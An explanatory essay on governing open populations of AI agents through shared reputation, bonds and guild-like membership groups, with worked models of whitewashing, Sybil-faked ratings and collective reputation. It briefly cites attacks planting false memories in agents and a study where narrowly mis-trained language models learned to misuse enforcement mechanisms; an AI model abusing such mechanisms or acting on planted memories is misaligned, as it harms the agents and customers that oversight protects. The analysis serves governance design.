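# Accountable membership groups for AI agents: can shared reputation and self-policing govern an open population?

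## What is an accountable membership group, and what problem would it solve for AI agents?

An accountable membership group admits AI agents, sets rules for them, can expel them, and loses something when a member breaks the rules. Merchant guilds, craft guilds and self-governing professions such as medicine are older human versions. For AI agents the idea is still mostly a proposal, meant to solve the problem of trust between strangers. When someone wants to hire an agent they have never dealt with, no authority has vetted it, and if it does the work badly, it may have dropped its name within a week.

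Here, an AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions, such as buying, writing code or contracting with others, with little step-by-step direction. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and can change or stop it. The agent's configuration is the model, instructions, memory and tools that determine how it behaves, and the operator can swap any of these overnight without changing the agent's name. A penalty therefore does little unless it reaches somebody who can change the agent, which is why Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, wants accountability to rest on identifiable people or organisations.

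Many agents work inside a single company, where engineers give each one its role and can switch off the whole system. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) contrasts these with internet-wide agents, which are released by different people, find one another through open registries, and have no common controller. They form an open population, which anyone may join without permission from a central authority. Ruan's main example includes Moltbook, a social network for agents with more than 770,000 registered accounts, about 12% of which were active in the period researchers analysed.

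Agents also spend money. Grigera Naón's *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (October 2026) reported a count by the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis of more than 138 million agent payments on Base, a blockchain network. That count reveals little about how often agents hire strangers. ASPERN's live dashboard, *Agent-rail traffic, day by day*, showed about 413,000 jobs between agents on Base in late 2026 and about $1.0 million settled in all, or roughly $2.40 a job if the two counts cover the same work. It also traced 87% of the agent payments it reads to 446 addresses. So the open population exists, but the trade inside it is small and concentrated. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect it to become vast by default, with few barriers to stop its failures from spreading into the human economy.

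### Reputation as information and as a sanction

Reputation serves a customer in two ways. First, it helps predict the quality of an agent's work, because if the last fifty pieces held up, the next one probably will too. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats reputation this way, describing a mechanism that tracks an agent's past conduct and shows the history to those who deal with the agent. Second, reputation punishes bad conduct. An agent with a bad record loses future business, and an operator who foresees the loss has a reason to behave now. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) gives the economists' usual account of how this works between strangers, in which records let future trading partners see and punish bad behaviour even though they were not its victims.

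A hypothetical example shows how large the punishment must be to deter cheating. Suppose a code audit sells for $50 and costs $40 in computing to do properly. An honest operator earns $10 a job, while one who skips the checks gains an extra $40 once. Even if customers always find out, skipping the checks is profitable unless it costs the operator more than four future jobs. If the operator can start again under a new name for $5 and win customers immediately, the penalty for cheating is only $5.

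A reputation record can stop predicting an agent's conduct while still deterring misconduct, or the reverse. If an operator changes the agent's configuration, the old record no longer predicts its conduct, although the operator may still have a good deal to lose. Changing only the agent's name leaves the agent itself the same but removes the threat of lost business. AI systems can also copy, split and merge, as *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out, so it is sometimes unclear whose record should suffer. A membership group is meant to attach the record to something that lasts longer than any one agent's name.

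### Forty auditors under one name

Suppose forty agents, run by different operators, audit code for strangers and sell the service under one group name. This is plausible, since *AgentReputation* (2026), a design for scoring agents, assumes that they will write patches, review code and audit its security. A customer, who may be a person or another agent, sends in a program, and one of the forty reports whether it is safe to run. A lazy audit and a careful one can both report "no problems found", and the difference may not show for months.

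For this to be a membership group in the full sense, it needs five features.

- **Admission.** The group decides who joins. It might set each candidate to work on programs with planted flaws, and ask who operates it.
- **Rules.** Members know what an audit must cover and what evidence they must keep.
- **Monitoring.** Somebody checks. Members might rerun a sample of one another's audits.
- **Shared exposure.** When one member does wrong, the others lose something.
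- **Expulsion.** The group can take its name away from a member for good.

Three of these features have a long history. Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries, found that rules on membership, monitoring and sanctions helped to sustain cooperation, and Törnberg takes her work as a starting point for agents. Shared exposure motivates members to uphold the other features, because an auditor with nothing at stake in a colleague's work has little reason to use computing time to check it.

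Shared exposure can do damage without the other features. In an early simulation, *Group Reputation Supports Beneficent Norms* (Hales, 2002), 50 simple software agents gathered food on a small grid. Some followed a norm against taking food that belonged to another agent, while others stole whenever they were strong enough. The norm-followers told each other who had cheated, and in one version they blamed a thief's whole group. This worked very well when every group consisted entirely of followers or entirely of cheats, because an agent could then judge a stranger whom nobody had met. In mixed groups it wiped out the norm. Followers stopped respecting the property of innocent agents who shared a group with a thief, which made the followers look like thieves, and bad reputations spread. Baranski, Bartz-Beielstein and colleagues found a milder effect in simulations of the prisoner's dilemma,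 a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better by cooperating. Cooperative agents lost reputation when they were in groups where cheating was more common. Hales's groups were categories that other agents used, and they had no power to choose their members. A real group would use admission and expulsion to try to become uniform enough to deserve a single reputation.

### Three ways to share the cost

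Suppose one of the forty passes a program with a serious flaw, and the customer loses $200,000. The other thirty-nine could suffer in three ways.

The group's members share a name, so customers who hear that one of them failed may stop hiring any of them. This can happen without a contract, but nobody can predict how large the loss will be, because it depends on whether the news spreads and whether customers see the member that failed as typical of the group or as an exception.

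The members may share money. If each operator has deposited a bond of $5,000, the pool holds exactly enough to repay the customer, and every member knows in advance the most it can lose. But a $2 million failure would also cost the members no more than this one did. Percival Labs' *Vouch*, which the company describes as live and open source, is close to this type. It offers "community staking", in which other people's deposits back an agent.

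Members may instead share access. A marketplace that supplies most of the group's work could suspend all forty members until they have dealt with the culprit. This penalty is quick and may well exceed any bond. But it requires a gatekeeper outside the group, and it falls equally on members who could have caught the bad audit and those who could not.

A group can combine the three, but each requires something different from outsiders. A shared name needs attentive customers, shared money needs someone to rule on claims, and shared access needs a marketplace willing to turn away forty sellers at once.

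### How a group differs from its neighbours

Membership groups are easy to confuse with the several other bodies that already list, check or insure agents. A useful way to tell them apart is to ask who loses when one agent does harm.

| Body | Which agents are in it | Who loses when one of them does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Registry | Any that file an entry | That agent's operator, if anyone |
| Platform | Any whose operators accept its terms | The platform, in custom and good name |
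| Firm | Those its owner deploys | The owner |
| Insurer | Those whose operators pay a premium and meet its conditions | The insurer, up to the policy limit |
| Membership group | Those the group admits | The other members |

The largest experiment so far, ERC-8004, is of the first kind. It is a proposed standard for agent registries, and its contracts have been live on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026. They let agents register an identity, collect feedback and ask for independent checks of their work. *AgentValve* (2026), which proposes a safer way for agents to authorise payments, cites measurements showing that the feedback rarely comes with declared evidence that any transaction took place. By late 2026, ASPERN had read almost 1.7 million ERC-8004 registrations, and only 12% had a readable description of the agent. Neither the registry nor the other agents listed in it lose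 anything when entries are junk.

Despite its name, Agent Guild is a scoring system, because agents do not choose their fellow members. It has no admissions committee, and its operator cannot promote anyone. Instead, it computes each agent's standing from signed evidence. This design may be sensible, since it leaves no gatekeeper to bribe. Mutual insurance is closer to a membership group, because policyholders own the insurer and share one another's losses. If a mutual insurer also inspected its members and expelled careless ones, it would be hard to distinguish from a membership group with shared money.

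### The case for groups, and the case against

The first argument in favour is that a group gives customers a longer record to judge. Suppose each auditor does 25 jobs a year, and a good auditor misses a serious flaw in 1% of them while a poor one misses one in 4%. After a year, the good auditor has a 78% chance of a clean record and the poor one has a 36% chance, so a customer learns little from comparing two clean records. A group of forty auditors does 1,000 jobs in the same year, with about 10 failures at the good rate and about 40 at the poor rate, a difference that customers can easily see. They can then estimate how good the average member is, though they can't use the group's record to identify a bad one.

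The argument relies on the members themselves for that. They do the same work, so they can rerun a colleague's audit and may notice when an agent starts returning verdicts suspiciously fast. They also deal with one another repeatedly, unlike most customers. *A Theory of Community Formation and Social Hierarchy* (Athey, Calvano and Jha, 2016) models a world in which people can easily cheat a partner and leave, with little outside enforcement. In the model, trust survives when people stay loyal to smaller communities where they meet again.

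Californian prisons are a grimmer example. *From Personal to Prison Gangs*, an essay that draws on a book by David Friedman, describes how inmates relied on an informal code backed by personal reputation when the state held about 5,000 prisoners. By 1970 there were more than 25,000, prisoners moved between prisons more often, and nobody could keep track of everyone. Gangs took over, each disciplining its own affiliates and negotiating with the others, so an inmate needed to know only a handful of gangs. Homicides fell sharply because killings led to lockdowns, which the gangs hated. But the change also brought rigid racial segregation and armed groups with interests of their own. This is one case, and the essay's claim that all growing societies follow the pattern is much too strong, but it shows that groups can keep order among strangers and can also do serious harm.

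The first objection to groups of agents is that the forty auditors are competitors, and a single body with common rules and private channels would give them what they need to fix prices. They could also use their power over admission to keep out a forty-first auditor that is cheaper or better than they are. They could abuse the power to punish as well. In the simulations of *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), language models with a narrow fault in their training discovered how to misuse enforcement mechanisms without being trained on examples of misuse.

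The most serious objection is that shared exposure gives members a reason to hide wrongdoing once it has happened, as well as a reason to prevent it. Suppose a member reruns a colleague's audit and finds a flaw that the colleague missed and no customer has noticed. If the member reports it and the group announces it, all forty members lose business, but if everyone keeps quiet, perhaps nobody loses anything. The strength of this objection depends largely on how likely outsiders are to find out anyway, and on whether the group suffers less when it exposes its own members than when someone else does.

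### Where the proposal comes from

No single author seems to have originated the idea. The closest scholarly source is a passage in Hadfield and Koh, who note that before the modern regulatory state, traders solved problems of trust by keeping records of past conduct or by forming "excludable clubs". They add that people built those institutions for people, and that agents will need digital ones. They discuss in detail registration, legal responsibility and something like occupational licensing for agents, but they do not design a club.

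The boldest version comes from *The Guild Mark*, in which the blogger mantecanaut predicts that agents will "re-derive the guild" whether or not anyone plans it. Mantecanaut argues that an agent hiring a code auditor has no courts or credentials to rely on, roughly like a medieval buyer, so the medieval solution will return: a common standard, a way to attest that work meets it, and something at stake for whoever attests. Mantecanaut has an interest in this prediction, as the operator of BrackOracle, a prototype that sells safety checks to agents for fractions of a cent. The argument explains why trusted marks should appear but is weaker on why groups should. BrackOracle itself operates alone, so no fellow member shares the penalty when it gets a verdict wrong. The same pressures could just as well produce dominant platforms or insurers.

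mantecanaut also holds that nobody can build a guild on purpose. Törnberg takes nearly the opposite view, that researchers should design institutions for agents and run matched populations under different rules to see which work. The wider case for institutions has other supporters. Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, argue that agents which each behave well alone can still do harm together when they draw on limited shared resources. Yet support for institutions is not always support for groups. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, a memo from September 2026, sets out five areas for action that include agent IDs, incident reporting, liability and insurance. Membership groups are not among them.

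As of December 2026, nobody appears to have tested a group with all five features on a large open population of agents. Törnberg runs MoltJournal, a scientific journal for research agents that holds persistent operators accountable and requires those who publish to review. But its rules, as described, don't penalize one operator for another's bad paper, and the comparative experiments are still only planned. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) doubt that a society of agents exists yet to be governed. By their definition, agents that meet on the open internet with no common rules and no way to settle disputes are a crowd rather than a society.

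## Why is the reputation of a single AI agent a weak check?

A bad record deters an operator only if the operator has to keep it. Sellers usually escape a bad record by dropping the identity attached to it and returning under a new one, which economists call whitewashing. Online sellers could do this long before AI agents existed, but an agent's operator can do it in seconds, run thousands of names at once, and replace everything behind a name without changing the name.

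### The price of being new

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies markets where people can freely change their names. *Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) describes the resulting dilemma. Customers can't tell an honest newcomer from a cheat who has just come back under a new name. Distrusting all newcomers makes the honest ones suffer for what the cheats did, but trusting them lets the cheats return without penalty. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable pattern of behaviour does better than one in which newcomers must accept some loss before anyone trusts them.

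The auditor in the earlier example earns $10 on an honest job and gains an extra $40 by skipping the checks. Suppose customers only hire auditors who have first done two unpaid audits of programs whose flaws the customers already know. Each trial costs $40 in computing, so a cheat has to spend $80 to get back in. That is twice what the cheating brought in, so whitewashing no longer pays. But every honest newcomer also spends $80, the profit on eight jobs, and some who would have done good work won't bother. The dues have become an entry barrier, a cost that keeps newcomers out whether or not they are trustworthy. They also work only if customers keep requiring the trials, because a single large customer who waives them lets every cheat back in.

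The dilemma would disappear if someone could limit each operator to one name, but an open population has no one who can do that.

### One operator, many names

Free names also allow Sybil attacks, in which one party runs many false identities at once to gain influence or fake a record. For example, an auditor with no customers can invent fifty and have each of them praise its work. John Douceur showed in 2002 that such attacks are always possible unless a central authority limits how many identities each party can have.

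Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in 2005 that the only symmetric scoring formulas that resist Sybil attacks, in which one operator runs many fake accounts, are trivial ones, such as giving everybody the same score. A formula is symmetric if it scores agents purely from the pattern of who rated whom and gives no account special treatment. To attack such a formula, an operator can copy the whole market, with a fake account for every real one and fake ratings that match the real ones exactly. A script can do this copying, which would be extremely laborious for people. The copy of the best agent has to get the best agent's score because the pattern around it is identical, so the operator now owns a top-rated agent.

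The solution is to give some accounts special treatment. *AgentValve* describes a system that starts from a set of accounts assumed to be honest and lets each agent extend a limited amount of trust to others. Suppose honest agents have extended trust worth $10 to each of two accounts in a cheat's network. Honest agents can then never have more than $20 in total at risk in that network at one time, however many names the cheat uses. In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, on a network built from Ethereum transactions, the money at risk stayed within this limit. But somebody has to choose the first trusted accounts, and newcomers who want to sell must again pay dues, this time as a fee for a first link to one of those accounts.

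### What happened in the ERC-8004 registries

The ERC-8004 registries record feedback on agents, but an agent can easily get a new name. In *ERC-8004*, De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) also planned a separate registry for independent checks of agents' work. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) found no such registry running on any of the three blockchains they studied up to 13 May 2026, so customers there had only the feedback to go on.

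An agent's owner and authorised operators can't rate it, but anyone else can, without showing that they ever hired it. An owner can get round this rule by opening another wallet. Identities are also transferable tokens, so a buyer can acquire an agent's good record along with its name. According to Ethereum's own text of the standard, Sybil attacks remain possible. The standard leaves it to others to build services that decide which reviewers to believe. It would be unfair to judge the registry as a finished reputation system, but it is poor raw material for one.

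On each blockchain, between 98.7% and 100% of the feedback came with no evidence of a payment or a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had sent any payment of the type that agents there commonly use. Xiong and colleagues then traced the source of the first funds in each reviewer's wallet and flagged reviewers who shared a source.

| Blockchain | Reviewers flagged as Sybils | Rated agents with no feedback left after removing them | Median cost of posting one rating |
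|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 15.8% | $0.055 |
| BNB Smart Chain | 59.2% | 77.9% | $0.0042 |
| Base | 90.6% | 86.8% | $0.0027 |

A common source of funds doesn't prove that one person controls the wallets, since a company might fund many of them for honest reasons. But the largest flagged groups also went through long lists of agents, giving the same few scores with the same labels, which looks much more like the work of a script than of customers.

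Faking a score is cheap because the registry's built-in summary is a plain average. If an agent has ten ratings that average 80 out of 100, ten perfect ratings, which cost less than three cents on Base, will lift its average to 90. The median agent needed only one perfect rating to pass 90. A rival can ruin a good record just as easily because the contract accepts numbers far outside the usual scale. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought its average down to zero. A careful customer can ignore extreme values and unknown reviewers, but may then have no ratings left to use.

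Later figures show that the feedback comes from relatively few addresses. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), since extended to 1 September 2026, counted 530,266 registered agents on 16 blockchains. (ASPERN's later count is about three times as high, perhaps because it also covers more blockchains.) The 505,567 pieces of feedback counted in *Web3 × AI Agents* came from only 21,872 addresses. On BNB Chain, 108 addresses wrote 29,626 entries, an average of about 274 each. On Gnosis, a smaller blockchain, a single address wrote all the feedback.

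Shen and colleagues conclude that a reputation registry controlled by a few dozen addresses gives no more assurance than an empty one. That goes a little too far, because an inspector would also write hundreds of entries, and a single competent inspector could be more informative than a thousand casual customers. But readers can't tell from a wallet address whether it belongs to an inspector or to a friend of the agent's owner.

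### The same name, a different agent

Hu and colleagues argue that reputation would fail for agents built on language models even if new identities were hard to get and all feedback were genuine. They say it depends on eight conditions that people mostly meet and agents don't. The rated party must keep one identity, behave consistently, and deal with the same parties repeatedly. Both the rated party and the community must remember what happened, and third parties must be able to observe the rated party's conduct. A bad reputation must hurt the rated party, a new identity must be hard to get, and bystanders must learn from seeing others punished.

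They trace the failure to four features of agents.

- **No fixed boundary.** An operator can replace any part of an agent's configuration, so nothing settles whether it is still the same agent.
- **No stable character.** The same model behaves differently under different instructions. In one experiment they cite, telling a model to adopt a persona made its output up to six times as toxic.
- **Detachable memory.** A deployed model's internal parameters don't change with experience. What it "remembers" of a punishment sits in files that the operator can wipe and an attacker can alter. One attack planted false memories with a success rate of 98.2%.
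- **No uniqueness.** Anybody who has the parts can run a thousand copies, and a punished agent can be back within seconds.

These features allow three ways of laundering a reputation. One is ordinary whitewashing, or starting over under a new identity. Another is forking, in which somebody copies a trusted agent, alters the copy, and uses its resemblance to the original to gain trust. The copier may not need access to the original's files, since researchers have reproduced models by sending them questions and recording the answers.

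The third way, the configuration swap, is the hardest to deal with. Suppose an operator audits code with an expensive model for a year, collects excellent ratings, and then switches to a cheap model under the same name. The ratings stay, although they describe an agent that no longer exists. The operator may not intend the swap, because model suppliers sometimes update their models without notice. Raising the price of a new name doesn't help and, if anything, gives the operator more reason to keep the old name and change the configuration behind it.

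Hu and colleagues respond to the objection that models will become more stable by arguing that the operator can still replace a stable configuration. Continuous learning, they say, would give models a real memory of being punished, but it would also keep changing their behaviour, so old ratings would predict less. They accept that human identity is fluid too, but note that nobody can copy a person or reset one to an earlier state. Their title draws a comparison with dissociative identity disorder, a condition in which one person has two or more distinct personality states. They say they are comparing the legal problem of deciding who is responsible for what, which courts have struggled with for over a century, and not the suffering.

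The most important objection is that society could hold the operator responsible. The paper accepts that this works today, when most agents have an operator somebody can find. It expects this to work less well as agents hire other agents and the person at the end of the chain has little control over the outcome, and to fail altogether for agents that pay for their own computing and have no owner. A related objection is that reputation works for companies, which have no bodies or feelings either. The paper answers that a company's reputation rests on people, because shareholders can lose wealth and employees can lose jobs.

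That answer weakens their own conclusion that reputation can't govern agents and should be replaced by constraints built into protocols. If reputation works for a company because the people behind it lose money, it can also work for an agent whose operator loses money, even if the agent itself doesn't feel or remember anything. Two narrower but still serious objections remain: ratings go stale when an agent's configuration changes, and some operators may be out of reach of any penalty.

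### How large would a bond have to be?

One way to give operators something to lose is to require a bond, a deposit that they forfeit if they cheat. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models how a bond and a reputation would interact. An agent's reputation in the model consists of its level, which is how good the ratings are, and its maturity, which is how much evidence supports them. A perfect score from three customers therefore counts for less than one from three thousand. Level and maturity together determine how much business customers entrust to the agent. In each period the agent either serves its customers honestly or takes what it can and starts again with almost no reputation.

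Let *v* be the value that the agent handles in one period, and *s* the bond as a share of that value. Four other quantities matter:

- *θ* is the share of the value that a cheat could take.
- *f* is the fee for honest work, also as a share of the value.
- *κ* is the fixed cost of getting back into business after cheating.
- *a* is the cost of having money locked up in the bond, as a share of the bond.

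An agent that cheats takes *θv*, but loses the bond *sv* and pays *κ*. An honest agent earns *fv*, less the cost of the locked-up money, *asv*. Looking only at the current period, honesty is at least as profitable when

*fv − asv ≥ θv − sv − κ*

Moving the terms with *s* to one side and dividing by *v* gives

*s ≥ (θ − f − κ/v) / (1 − a)*

An agent that buys computing for its clients might handle $10,000 a month. Suppose it could steal half of that (*θ* = 0.5), its honest fee is 5% (*f* = 0.05), starting again would cost $1,000 (*κ/v* = 0.1), and locked-up money costs it 2% (*a* = 0.02). The bond must then be at least 0.35/0.98, or about 36% of the value handled, which is $3,571. With that bond, the agent would make the same amount by cheating ($5,000 − $3,571 − $1,000 = $429) as by working honestly ($500 fee − $71 for the locked-up money = $429).

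A bond of more than a third of everything it handles is a lot to ask of an agent that earns 5%. These inputs are only illustrative. The baseline values that Gatta and colleagues use in their simulations, which include a cheat who can take 70%, imply a bond of around 60%. Nobody seems to have measured the real figures for any market in agents' services.

The cost of starting again is fixed, so it matters less as the agent handles more money. If our buyer handled only $2,000 a month, the $1,000 cost of returning would deter it without a bond. At $100,000 a month, that cost is only 1% of what the buyer handles, and the bond has to rise to about 45%.

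### Why a good reputation can raise the temptation

An excellent reputation can make an AI agent riskier to hire, because customers trust it with more and its operator can therefore steal more. The operator would also lose more by cheating, so whether the reputation deters theft depends on how much the operator cares about the future.

Gatta and colleagues find a simple rule for the case where there is no bond and reputations change very slowly. Let *β* be what a dollar next month is worth to the operator today. The temptation to cheat grows with reputation if *θ* is greater than *f*/(1 − *β*), the value today of earning the fee on one dollar of business every month forever. In our example, the two are equal when *β* is 0.9. If *β* is 0.95, each extra dollar of monthly business brings future fees worth $1, more than the 50 cents the agent could take by cheating, so a better reputation makes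 the agent safer. If *β* is 0.8, the fees are worth only 25 cents, and a better reputation makes the agent more dangerous.

Even a patient operator would value next month's dollar at only 80 cents if they saw a one-in-five chance that a better model would put their agent out of business by then. The same discount fits an operator planning fraud, whose agent does thousands of tiny jobs honestly to build up a record within hours and then cheats on one large job.

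A bond can reverse the effect. With the 36% bond, a cheat would keep only about 14 cents of each extra dollar, before paying the fixed cost of starting again. The future fees, minus the cost of the bond, would be worth more, about 21 cents, even to the impatient operator.

The one-period formula leaves out these future earnings. It therefore usually sets the bond higher than necessary for an agent with steady customers, which would lose months of income as well as its deposit. The formula also ignores the cost of doing good work, which a cheat saves, and this has the opposite effect. It also assumes that cheats always lose their bonds. If they lost them only half the time, and nothing else changed, the bond in our example would have to be about 73%. In code audits, cheats could lose their bonds even less often, because a missed flaw may stay hidden for months.

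In the model, a larger bond also leads honest agents to put less effort into their work, because they must lock up more money for each extra customer, which reduces their profit. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest bond that still prevents cheating.

They also find that, in their simulations, cheating is generally profitable in fewer situations if a cheat has to start again from nothing than if it can carry on under its old name with a lower score. This is consistent with Friedman and Resnick, because starting again is a severe punishment when customers give newcomers almost no business, which is another way of charging dues.

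### What a group could repair

A membership group could give an operator a reason to keep its name. If one of our forty auditors cheats and the group expels it, the operator loses the group's name and the business that came with it. The operator can still get a new name for free, but that name is worth little if customers hire only members, and rejoining requires passing an admissions check on who is behind the name. The group can also provide what Cheng and Friedman's theorem shows to be necessary, a set of accounts whose reports are given more weight than a stranger's. Newcomers would still pay dues, but a group that knows an operator's history could set them lower than a market of strangers would. It is less certain that members would then behave well, because each would bear only part of the damage it did to the shared name, a problem the economist Jean Tirole has modelled.

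Shared reputation doesn't work if groups are as easy to create as names. One operator could register forty agents, call them a guild, and have them vouch for each other. Customers would need a reason to trust the group itself, such as a long history, a large bond, or operators they can identify.

Even a genuine group has no automatic defence against the configuration swap. An admission test measures the auditor as it was when it took the test. If its operator switches to a cheaper model a month later, the auditor keeps its name, bond and membership, and the other thirty-nine members see no change. They may eventually detect the switch by rerunning some of its audits, but by then the group has vouched for the bad ones. An update to a shared model could also change several members on the same day without any action by their operators, because most of the agents in a 2025 index that Hu and colleagues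 cite ran on three families of models. Unless a group can tie each member's name to a particular configuration, it is vouching for work that a different agent may do.

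## When does a shared reputation keep members honest?

A member who cheats keeps the whole gain, while everyone in the group shares the damage to its reputation. Economists have built several models of when a shared reputation still keeps members honest. In all of them, outsiders must be able to learn something about members' conduct, but the models differ on whether a good reputation makes members more careful or less.

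Most of this work starts from *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1993; journal version 1996). Its central idea is that a group's past matters when outsiders can see each member's own past only imperfectly. Customers who could see everything an auditor had ever done would have no reason to ask about the auditor's colleagues. Some visibility is still necessary, because members would have no reason to protect the group's reputation if nobody could see anything an individual did.

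### Three kinds of member and a blurred record

Tirole's main example is corruption, but the model fits the forty code auditors just as well. Honest members never cheat, dishonest members always cheat, and opportunists cheat when it benefits them. Customers know how common each kind is, but not which kind they are hiring. Every month each auditor meets a new customer, who offers either a large job or a small one. Large jobs are better for both sides if the auditor is honest, but the customer loses more on them if the auditor cheats. A few members leave each month and the same number join.

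A customer does not always find out when an auditor has cheated, so an auditor with a clean record may be honest or may be a cheat whose past the customer has not heard about. To judge which is more likely, the customer has to consider how common cheats are in the group, so colleagues' past conduct affects even an auditor who had no part in it.

As an invented example, suppose 40% of members are honest, 10% are dishonest and 50% are opportunists, and one in ten members leaves each month. A large job is worth $100 to the auditor and a small one $20, and cheating on either earns an extra $30. Each customer has a 50% chance of learning about an auditor's past cheating, and offers a large job only to an auditor who seems at least 80% likely to do it honestly.

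### Two states that sustain themselves

Suppose first that the opportunists behave. The only cheats are then the dishonest 10%, and about 55% of them have records that look clean, either because they have just joined or because the customer hasn't heard. A clean record means a 94% chance of honest work, so customers offer large jobs. An opportunist who starts cheating gains $30 a month, but half of all later customers will offer only a small job, which costs the opportunist $40 a month on average. Honesty pays if

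*G < δx(B − b)*

where *G* is the gain from cheating, *x* is the chance that a customer learns of past cheating, *B* and *b* are the values of the large and small jobs, and *δ* is what a dollar next month is worth today, allowing for the chance that the member will have left. If *δ* is 0.85, the right-hand side is $34, and the opportunists stay honest.

Now suppose the opportunists cheat. A clean record means only a 55% chance of honest work, so customers offer small jobs to everybody, including auditors who have never cheated. An opportunist earns $20 by being honest and $50 by cheating, and a clean record brings no better jobs. The opportunists therefore keep cheating, and the customers are right to distrust them. This state is as self-sustaining as the good one, even though the members, customers and prices are the same.

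Better information can remove the bad state. With these figures, opportunists always cheat if customers learn of past cheating less than 44% of the time. If customers learn of it more than about 93% of the time, they can trust a clean record even in a group full of cheats. Between these rates, the group may settle into either state, depending on its history.

### How a scandal outlasts the members who caused it

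In Tirole's model, if cheating becomes so profitable for a single month that every opportunist does it, the good state may never come back, even after conditions return to normal.

The opportunists who cheated now have a bad mark on their records. In the simple version of the model, cheating again doesn't make that mark easier to discover, so they keep cheating. That explains the first few months, but these members gradually leave, and the newcomers who replace them have done nothing wrong.

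The newcomers suffer because customers can't tell when an auditor joined. Even if every new opportunist behaved perfectly, a clean record one month after the scandal would mean only a 62% chance of honest work, which wouldn't pass 80% until the eighth month. An opportunist who joins in the first month therefore expects at least seven months of small jobs. Cheating through those months is worth about $136 today, while the large jobs that a clean record might bring afterwards are worth at most $85. So the newcomer cheats, as do next month's newcomers, who face the same suspicion. After three years, about 98% of the members who were present at the scandal have gone, and customers still don't trust the group.

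A short clean-up doesn't reverse this. If the group forces everyone to behave for one month, the next newcomers still expect six months of suspicion, and with these figures they cheat as soon as the clean-up ends. A seven-month clean-up would make trust reasonable again, because enough of the tainted members would have left. Tirole presents this case, in which trust is destroyed by one bad month but not restored by one good one, as an example and does not claim to have proved that the pattern holds generally.

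This inheritance depends on customers not knowing how long a member has belonged. A group of AI agents could easily publish joining dates, which would let customers judge recent members separately. But the dates would help only if the admissions check caught former members returning under new names.

In Tirole's model, a bad record is also permanent, and conditions never change after the shock. *The Dynamics of Collective Reputation* (Levin, 2009) lets members repair their records and the cost of good work drift at random. Members would work well at very low costs and badly at very high ones, whatever their colleagues did. This limits how optimistic or pessimistic anyone can reasonably be, and leaves only one possible pattern of behaviour instead of two. Members work well when the cost is below a threshold, which is higher for a group with a better reputation.

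A respected group can therefore maintain its standards through a rise in costs that would cause standards to fall in a distrusted one. If computing became 30% more expensive, for instance, auditors in a respected group might keep checking properly while those in a distrusted group began to cut corners. To recover, the distrusted group might then need computing to become much cheaper than it was before the rise. Levin's version is more hopeful than Tirole's because a group can escape a bad reputation, though with difficulty. It also suggests that small improvements may achieve nothing.

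### When customers see only the group

In a second version of Tirole's model, customers see only the average quality of a firm's products, much as a car buyer doesn't know who assembled the car. The firm sometimes discovers who did bad work and fires them. This version is closer to an accountable membership group, which can watch and expel its members.

Again there are two possible states. Customers pay more for a well-regarded firm's products, and the workers share the proceeds, so they have a lot to lose if they are fired. A job at a poorly regarded firm is worth less, so the threat of losing it does less to prevent bad work, and the bad work keeps prices low. Tirole suggests that a firm in this state can only hope to recover by replacing its whole workforce, including the honest workers it can't identify. If that is too expensive, the firm may never recover.

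Tirole assumes that no other firm will hire a worker who has been fired. Groups of AI agents would have to arrange a similar exclusion themselves, perhaps by sharing lists of expelled operators. If a rival group admitted an expelled operator the next day for a $20 fee, expulsion would cost that operator little more than $20.

### How many members can share one name?

In Tirole's model, groups are so large that one member's conduct does not affect the group's reputation. In a small group it does, and this can be enough to deter cheating.

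Suppose the group's name is worth 100 to each member and a member gains 30 by cheating. Outsiders learn of a breach with probability 0.8, and when they do, the name loses 4/*n* of its value, where *n* is the number of members. A cheat's expected loss is

*0.8 × (4/n) × 100 = 320/n*

With 8 members this is 40, so a member doesn't benefit from cheating. Cheating becomes beneficial once the group reaches 11 members, and at 40 members, when the figure has fallen to 8, the benefit is large.

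The expected damage to the whole group is 320 in both cases. In the group of 40, the cheat bears 8 of it and the other 39 bear 312. The cheat is free riding, which means enjoying the group's good name while leaving others to earn it.

Now let the group expel members it catches, and suppose it catches a cheat with probability 0.3. An expelled member loses the full 100. A member who escapes still faces the expected loss of 8 from the damage to the name. The total for the group of 40 is

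*0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 8 = 35.6*

which is more than 30, so cheating no longer pays.

| Members | Expected loss from damage to the name | Expected loss when the group also expels | Does cheating for 30 pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40 | 58 | Never |
| 40 | 8 | 35.6 | Only without expulsion |
| 400 | 0.8 | 30.6 | Only without expulsion |

In a large group, the threat of expulsion provides almost all the deterrence. The shared reputation still matters because it makes membership worth having, but fear of damaging it hardly affects any one member. The deterrence is also only just strong enough. If the group of 40 caught fewer than about 24% of cheats, members would again gain by cheating.

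The threat of expulsion also weakens when the group's reputation loses value. If earlier breaches had cut its value to each member from 100 to 50, expulsion would cost only 50, and the expected loss in the group of 40 would fall to 17.8. To deter cheating, the group would have to catch about 57% of cheats instead of 24%, with less money to spend on looking for them. Tirole's poorly regarded firm faces the same problem.

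Neither penalty does much to deter an operator who plans to retire an agent next week. That operator will soon have no use for the group's name, so only a bond or some other penalty that outlasts membership would still be a reason to behave.

The example assumes that someone catches bad work. A member who checks colleagues' work supplies all the computing time but gets only a fortieth of the benefit, so members can free ride on monitoring as easily as on good work. Penalizing members for one another's failures is one possible remedy.

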